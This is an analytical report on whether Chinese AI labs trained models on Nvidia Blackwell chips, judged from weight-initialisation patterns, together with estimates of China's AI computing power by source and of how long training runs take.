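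In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Deccan Herald reported. DeepSeek released V4 two months later, and the study found that the weights of both versions match Blackwell, which supports the official's claim. DeepSeek could still have moved to Ascend chips for some of the later training.

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still started on Hopper chips. The companies could have used Blackwell chips later in development, and Tencent reportedly had access to thousands of them in Japan. As K2.7-Code shows, a new model's weights can mostly date from an earlier run. Such a model keeps the older pattern even if the company did all the recent work on newer hardware.

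DePue found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat 2.0. This is consistent with Meituan's statement that it trained the model on domestic chips, but it is weaker evidence than a positive match would be. The search would also have found nothing if Meituan had used Nvidia chips with an unusual seed, or had generated the starting values on an ordinary processor.

### From the first weights to the full training run

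A modern chip can generate the starting values in seconds or minutes, while pre-training occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A developer could in principle generate the starting values on one Blackwell server, save them and train the model on other hardware.

Developers usually have little reason to create a model's first weights on one kind of chip and train it on another. The program that trains a model normally also creates its first weights, on the same chips, so the chip that the pattern indicates is probably the one that at least began the training. The study presents this as an inference that the pattern supports but does not prove. Its wording is less careful elsewhere, where it lists six models that "read as Blackwell-trained". Press reports often dropped the distinction too. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* called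 the results "strong evidence" that the developers had used Blackwells for training, and Owen points out that TechCrunch also wrote about training when the study had established only which chips created the first weights.

The pattern also does not show which chips a company used after pre-training. A company might pre-train a model on Blackwell chips, run reinforcement learning on Hopper chips and serve users with Ascend chips, and the published weights would still match only Blackwell.

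A chip leaves the same pattern in the weights wherever it is located, so the pattern cannot show whether the Blackwells were smuggled into China or rented in a country such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies could generally use them lawfully until November 2026. The GB200 and GB300 readings may make rental slightly more likely, because Nvidia mainly sells these chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72, which are harder to dismantle and install discreetly than an ordinary eight-chip server. But this only makes smuggling less convenient, and smugglers have handled very large shipments before.

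The method also can't test many models. ByteDance has one of the largest reported leases of Blackwell chips, but it keeps its main Doubao models closed, so there are no weights to examine. Baidu builds its ERNIE models in its own software framework, PaddlePaddle, so a test designed for PyTorch can't read a model such as ERNIE-5.5. The six positive results are therefore a minimum and can't be used to calculate what share of Chinese models started on Blackwell.

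### The estimated size of the clusters

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each run needed. DePue divided each model's estimated training compute by a Blackwell chip's speed at 35% utilisation and assumed that most runs lasted two to three months. The estimates do not come from the pattern, which would look the same on a cluster of 100 chips or 10,000.

| Model | Fewest chips | Best estimate | Most chips |
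|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This is encouraging, but V3 is an easy case because DeepSeek published its token count, while Moonshot has not published K3's. If K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens with 16-bit arithmetic, the same assumptions give about 3,200 to 4,900 chips, which is above the study's best estimate but well within its range. Antipov reports about 4,500 chips for K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, perhaps from another version of the study.

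Each of these figures would be a small share of the chips that Chinese companies have reportedly rented or smuggled. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be enough for all five runs at once, even at the upper ends of the study's ranges, which total 27,000 chips.

The study estimates the price of the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million, and of all five at more than half a billion dollars. It assumes $70,000 per chip, based on the reported cost of ByteDance's Malaysian installation. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 alone costs about $40,000, so the $70,000 figure probably includes servers and networking. Renting 2,500 Blackwells for two and a half months at $4 per chip-hour would have cost a developer far less, about $18 million.

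### Replication and ways to hide the trace

DePue published his code and samples of the weights. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings by 16 November. A full replication would require the models and several kinds of Nvidia chips, but anyone with a B300 can check part of the work by running PyTorch with the published seed and seeing whether the rows of V4-Flash appear. A false claim would therefore be easy to expose, which matters because DePue used to work for a competitor of the companies he examined.

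Developers could settle some of the remaining questions by publishing their training logs, but DeepSeek has been reluctant to discuss its training hardware. It did not respond when The Information reported in December 2025 that the company was using smuggled Blackwell chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

The official who discussed V4 in February also said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from the model. If DeepSeek tried to remove them, it missed this one. Now that the method is public, hiding the trace should be simple. A developer can generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, or pick a seed at random from the full range, which is too large for a search like DePue's to cover. Neither step should make the model worse. The lack of a Blackwell pattern in a future model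 will therefore be weaker evidence that its developer had no Blackwells than it would have been before November 2026.

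## China's total computing power by source

The Blackwell pattern in a model's weights does not show how its developer got the chips, but national totals can at least show whether each possible source was large enough to matter. In the most recent comparison of the sources, from November 2026, Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk published a breakdown by source in spring 2026.

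### The four sources at the end of 2025

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | end of 2025 |
| Domestic accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | end of 2025, some small makers mid-2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | end of 2025 |
| Offshore rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | spring 2026 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

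The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total could be at one of these extremes only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the table overstates the uncertainty in the total.

Legal imports are the best-documented source because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Almost 1.5 million H20s make up three quarters of the chips in this row but about half of its computing power. They provide 224,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 220,000. Chinese companies also bought about 116,000 H800s, which are much better for training than H20s. In the domestic row, Huawei accounts for 701,000 H100e and nine smaller makers for the other 204,000.

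Offshore rental is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known and suspected clusters, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper end is all the capacity that cloud companies could rent out after serving the big American labs, so it is a ceiling on Chinese use. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000.

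Chinese developers can probably use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the communication delay, but training requires little data to move in or out of the data centre, and Tencent expects the new US rule on overseas data centres to affect its training schedule.

Other published totals are much smaller because they cover fewer sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100e. It counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, which is consistent with that estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the data list chips by owner, not user, so a chip that a cloud company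 rents to ByteDance appears under the cloud company. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to the data on 30 April 2026, which makes totals from before and after that date hard to compare.

Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China. In ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei accounts for 701,000 H100e and Nvidia's legal sales for 441,000. But nearly all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, and including them raises Nvidia's total to about 890,000, more than Huawei's.

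### Two checks on the total

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand. It calculated that serving users takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. It divided this by 55%, because chips that serve users are idle part of the time, and added 128,000 H100e for training, which gave about 558,000. It then assumed that 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any given moment and divided by that share to get 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly the supply-side total.

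The match is weaker than it looks because the 558,000 already includes idle chips, so the last step allows for idleness twice. In this calculation, only about 271,000 H100e are in use on average, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million. The 20% is also very uncertain. ChinaTalk's method gives 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%.

According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for the three sources of computing power inside China add up to 1.8 million. The official figure therefore supports the rough size of that total, although it is unclear whether it includes smuggled chips.

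### The smuggled share

Smuggled chips may make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's computing power, depending on the estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says the publicly alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, which implies that this supply is about 1.2 million H100e.

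The share also depends on what else the total includes. The 1.2 million figure seems to leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Using ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips raises the total to 1.36 million, and offshore rental adds another 1.03 million.

| Smuggled (H100e) | Share with 1.2 million legal and domestic | Share with smaller chipmakers | Share with offshore rental as well |
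|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 33% | 22% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 54% | 40% |

At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up a third of the computing power inside China and a fifth of what Chinese companies can use. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates affects these shares far more than the choice of total does.

### Counting foreign dies as foreign

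ChinaTalk's domestic row includes every chip that a Chinese company designed and sold. But TSMC could have supplied many of the dies in the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, with estimates of its maximum share ranging from 76% to 100%. The table moves chips with foreign dies out of the domestic row and leaves the total of 2.8 million unchanged.

| Share of Ascend computing power from TSMC dies | Remaining domestic chips (H100e) | Share of China's total |
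|---|---|---|
| none | 904,000 | 32% |
| half | 554,000 | 19% |
| 76% | 372,000 | 13% |
| all | 204,000 | 7% |

Almost every Ascend chip shipped before late 2025 contained foreign memory, so counting chips with foreign memory as foreign would have much the same effect as the last row. The remaining 204,000 H100e may not be fully Chinese either, since the published teardowns cover only Huawei chips.

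It makes sense to count these Ascends as domestic when asking whether Chinese engineers can design a chip and train on it. The lower rows are better for asking how much computing power China could have built without foreign factories. The answer to that second question has been changing in China's favour, because Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is running out and SMIC makes a growing share of the new ones.

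### Late 2026

By October 2026 China had the use of about 4.6 million H100e, including about a million through remote access, according to an Institute for Progress study that ServerNews describes. (By coincidence, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025. That figure counts chips, whatever their speed.)

A rough update of the end-of-2025 figures gives a similar total. It uses Epoch AI's median for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's and assumes offshore rental stayed at about a million.

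| Source | End of 2025 (H100e) | End of November 2026 (H100e) | What the update adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 500,000 | about 40,000 H200s, Grunewald's estimate |
| Domestic accelerators | 904,000 | 1.7 million | eleven months of Huawei's estimated output |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 880,000–1.1 million | smuggling at half or all of the 2025 rate |
| Offshore rental | 1.03 million | 1.0 million | nothing |
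| Total | 3.1 million | 4.1–4.3 million | |

Smuggled and rented chips make up 46% to 49% of the new total, which fits Grunewald's "almost half". Their share was 55% at the end of 2025 and fell because Huawei made so many chips in 2026, not because foreign chips left. The agreement between these totals is only weak evidence that they are right, because the Institute for Progress's estimate of one million rented H100e is close to ChinaTalk's figure and may come from it. The table also omits licensed H200s that Chinese companies own but must keep outside the mainland.

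More chips may have been smuggled than the table assumes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes power for servers and cooling, it would be enough for about 1.1 million H100s, or for 750,000 B200s at about 2 kilowatts each. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the B200s would have the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s.

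Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade data. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times the exports Taiwan reports sending to China. They concede that part of this gap only reflects differences in how importing and exporting countries record trade, and they rely more on prices. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average in 2026, far more than an ordinary server and about as much as one with eight advanced Nvidia chips.

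They put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The 40,000 legal H200s would fill 5,000 servers and account for about $2 billion of that. The other $9 billion would buy between 240,000 and 600,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would have brought in about 440,000 H100e by the end of November, so these data show no sign of a slowdown.

The Institute for Progress forecast that China's total would reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad, with about 65% of the total on chips designed in the United States. The forecast predates the US rule of 19 November 2026. If the rule keeps offshore rental at 1 million H100e and nothing else changes, the total would be 7 million and the US-designed share about 56%.

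### How long a training run takes

These totals are large compared with the needs of one model. The time a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × uptime × 86,400)

Uptime is the share of time the cluster makes progress, after subtracting breakdowns and restarts, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training a model the size of Kimi K3 takes 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP and would occupy 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs for about 49 days. The formula gives the same result for a chip speed of 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 30% utilisation and 75% uptime:

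2.4×10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 5×10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 0.75 × 86,400) ≈ 49 days

Their full range is 33 to 146 days. The next table shows how much depends on running the cluster well.

| Utilisation | 40% uptime | 60% uptime | 75% uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 139 days | 93 days | 74 days |
| 30% | 93 days | 62 days | 49 days |
| 40% | 69 days | 46 days | 37 days |

A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that a 30-day run would need about 81,000 950DT chips and a 90-day run about 27,000. If the developer could do most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the 950DT is twice as fast, it would need about half as many.

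They estimate that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically finish the run in about five days. A GB300 is about five times as fast as a 950DT, so with equal utilisation and uptime the run would take ten days. To finish in five, the Nvidia cluster would have to average about 44% of its theoretical speed over the whole run, compared with 22.5% for the Huawei cluster. DeepSeek got about a third of the H800's 16-bit speed when it trained V3, so five days is optimistic, and Nvidia's real advantage may be smaller than these two estimates suggest.

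If the final run used a fifth of the K3 programme's total computing, the whole programme would need 50,000 950DTs for about 245 days. If it used a tenth, the programme would need them for 16 months. A company that borrowed such a cluster for seven weeks could repeat a known training method but would have little chance to develop a new one.

### Scattered chips and competing uses

The 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate could pre-train K3 in less than half a day if they all worked as one machine, but they belong to many companies and are spread across many buildings. CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can bring enough computing power together in one place, which national totals don't show.

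Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the largest sites, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and estimated how many chips the buildings could power. They think the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000). Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match it.

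The campus has less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100e in the Institute for Progress's total. Its chips could still pre-train K3 in about 15 days, at 30% utilisation and 75% uptime, if they were all on one fast network and used by a single developer. But they are in several buildings, and Cottier and Bye think they probably serve many customers.

Developers also can't easily combine different makers' chips to train one model, because chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia use different software, network connections and number formats. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has done it. Some Chinese software can send separate jobs to different kinds of chips, so a company can run experiments and serve users on a mix of chips and save its largest uniform cluster for the main training run.

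Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued in 2025 that domestic chips were too scattered among developers and too often defective for frontier training. It said large training runs on them would be difficult but not impossible. Meituan has since reported a large run on domestic chips for LongCat 2.0, but such runs are still rare.

Most of the chips are also used for work other than training. ChinaTalk estimates that inference needs 431,000 H100e and training only 128,000. It puts China's yearly training at about 298 million H100e-hours. That would cover about 13 final runs the size of K3's, but only two or three complete programmes if each takes 1 to 2×10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate extrapolates from DeepSeek V3, so it may be too low for 2026.

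Inference is also growing faster. If Chinese AI use grows fivefold in a year, as ChinaTalk considers possible, inference would require about 2.2 million H100e, or half of China's total computing power in late 2026. Companies would then have to choose between serving their users and training the next model, even with the national total at a record high.

### Removing one source at a time

One way to judge how important each source was is to ask what Chinese developers would have done without it.

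| Source removed | Loss from the total at the end of 2025 | Large models that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 16% | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 |
| Domestic accelerators | 32% | LongCat 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 16% | possibly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 |
| Offshore rental | 36% | models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, possibly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 |

A developer who lost one source of chips would have turned to another, so the harm to training could be smaller than these percentages imply. It could also be larger if the lost chips were the best ones.

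Legal imports mattered most for the early models. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s when large-scale smuggling was only a year old and training on Ascends was much harder than it is now. DeepSeek could perhaps have rented the chips abroad instead. Without legal imports, China would also have had 1.5 million fewer H20s, and developers would have needed more of their other chips to serve users.

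LongCat needed domestic accelerators only because Meituan chose to train on them. About 10,000 H800s could have done the same work in the same time. Losing Chinese chips would have affected the other developers mainly indirectly, because all those models would have had to run on Nvidia hardware. In ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports alone could have covered the 128,000 H100e for training and left 332,000 for inference, about three quarters of what inference needed. So China could have kept training in 2025 without domestic chips, but with little capacity to spare. By late 2026, with more users and 1.7 million domestic H100e in the total, the loss would have been far more serious.

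Smuggled chips and offshore rental could largely replace each other for training a single model. K3 and V4 started training on Blackwell chips, which were never legal to sell to China, so their developers must have used one of these two sources. If smuggling had been impossible, Moonshot could have rented the chips abroad. The 36,000 B200s ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would have been enough for several runs the size of K3's.

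Losing offshore rental would have hurt the largest internet companies most. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. Tan is less sure that individual leases are large enough to matter, and considers INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That estimate is too pessimistic for a model like K3. By the formula, 2,300 B200s would take about eight months to train it, so INF Tech had roughly an eighth of the chips needed to train it in one month.

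If both sources had been closed, Chinese developers would have had no Blackwells. Moonshot could still have pre-trained K3 in about four months on 10,000 H800s at 75% uptime, if it could have obtained that many, which is nearly a tenth of all the H800s sold to China. The whole programme, including experiments, would have taken between a year and a half and three years on the same chips. Moonshot would probably have released K3 much later or built a smaller model.

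Since the US rule of November 2026, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, Nanos and colleagues write. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity there for five to seven years, according to Tan. Huawei can't quickly replace that capacity. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire output for 2026 at about 880,000 H100e, which is less than ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies were renting abroad.
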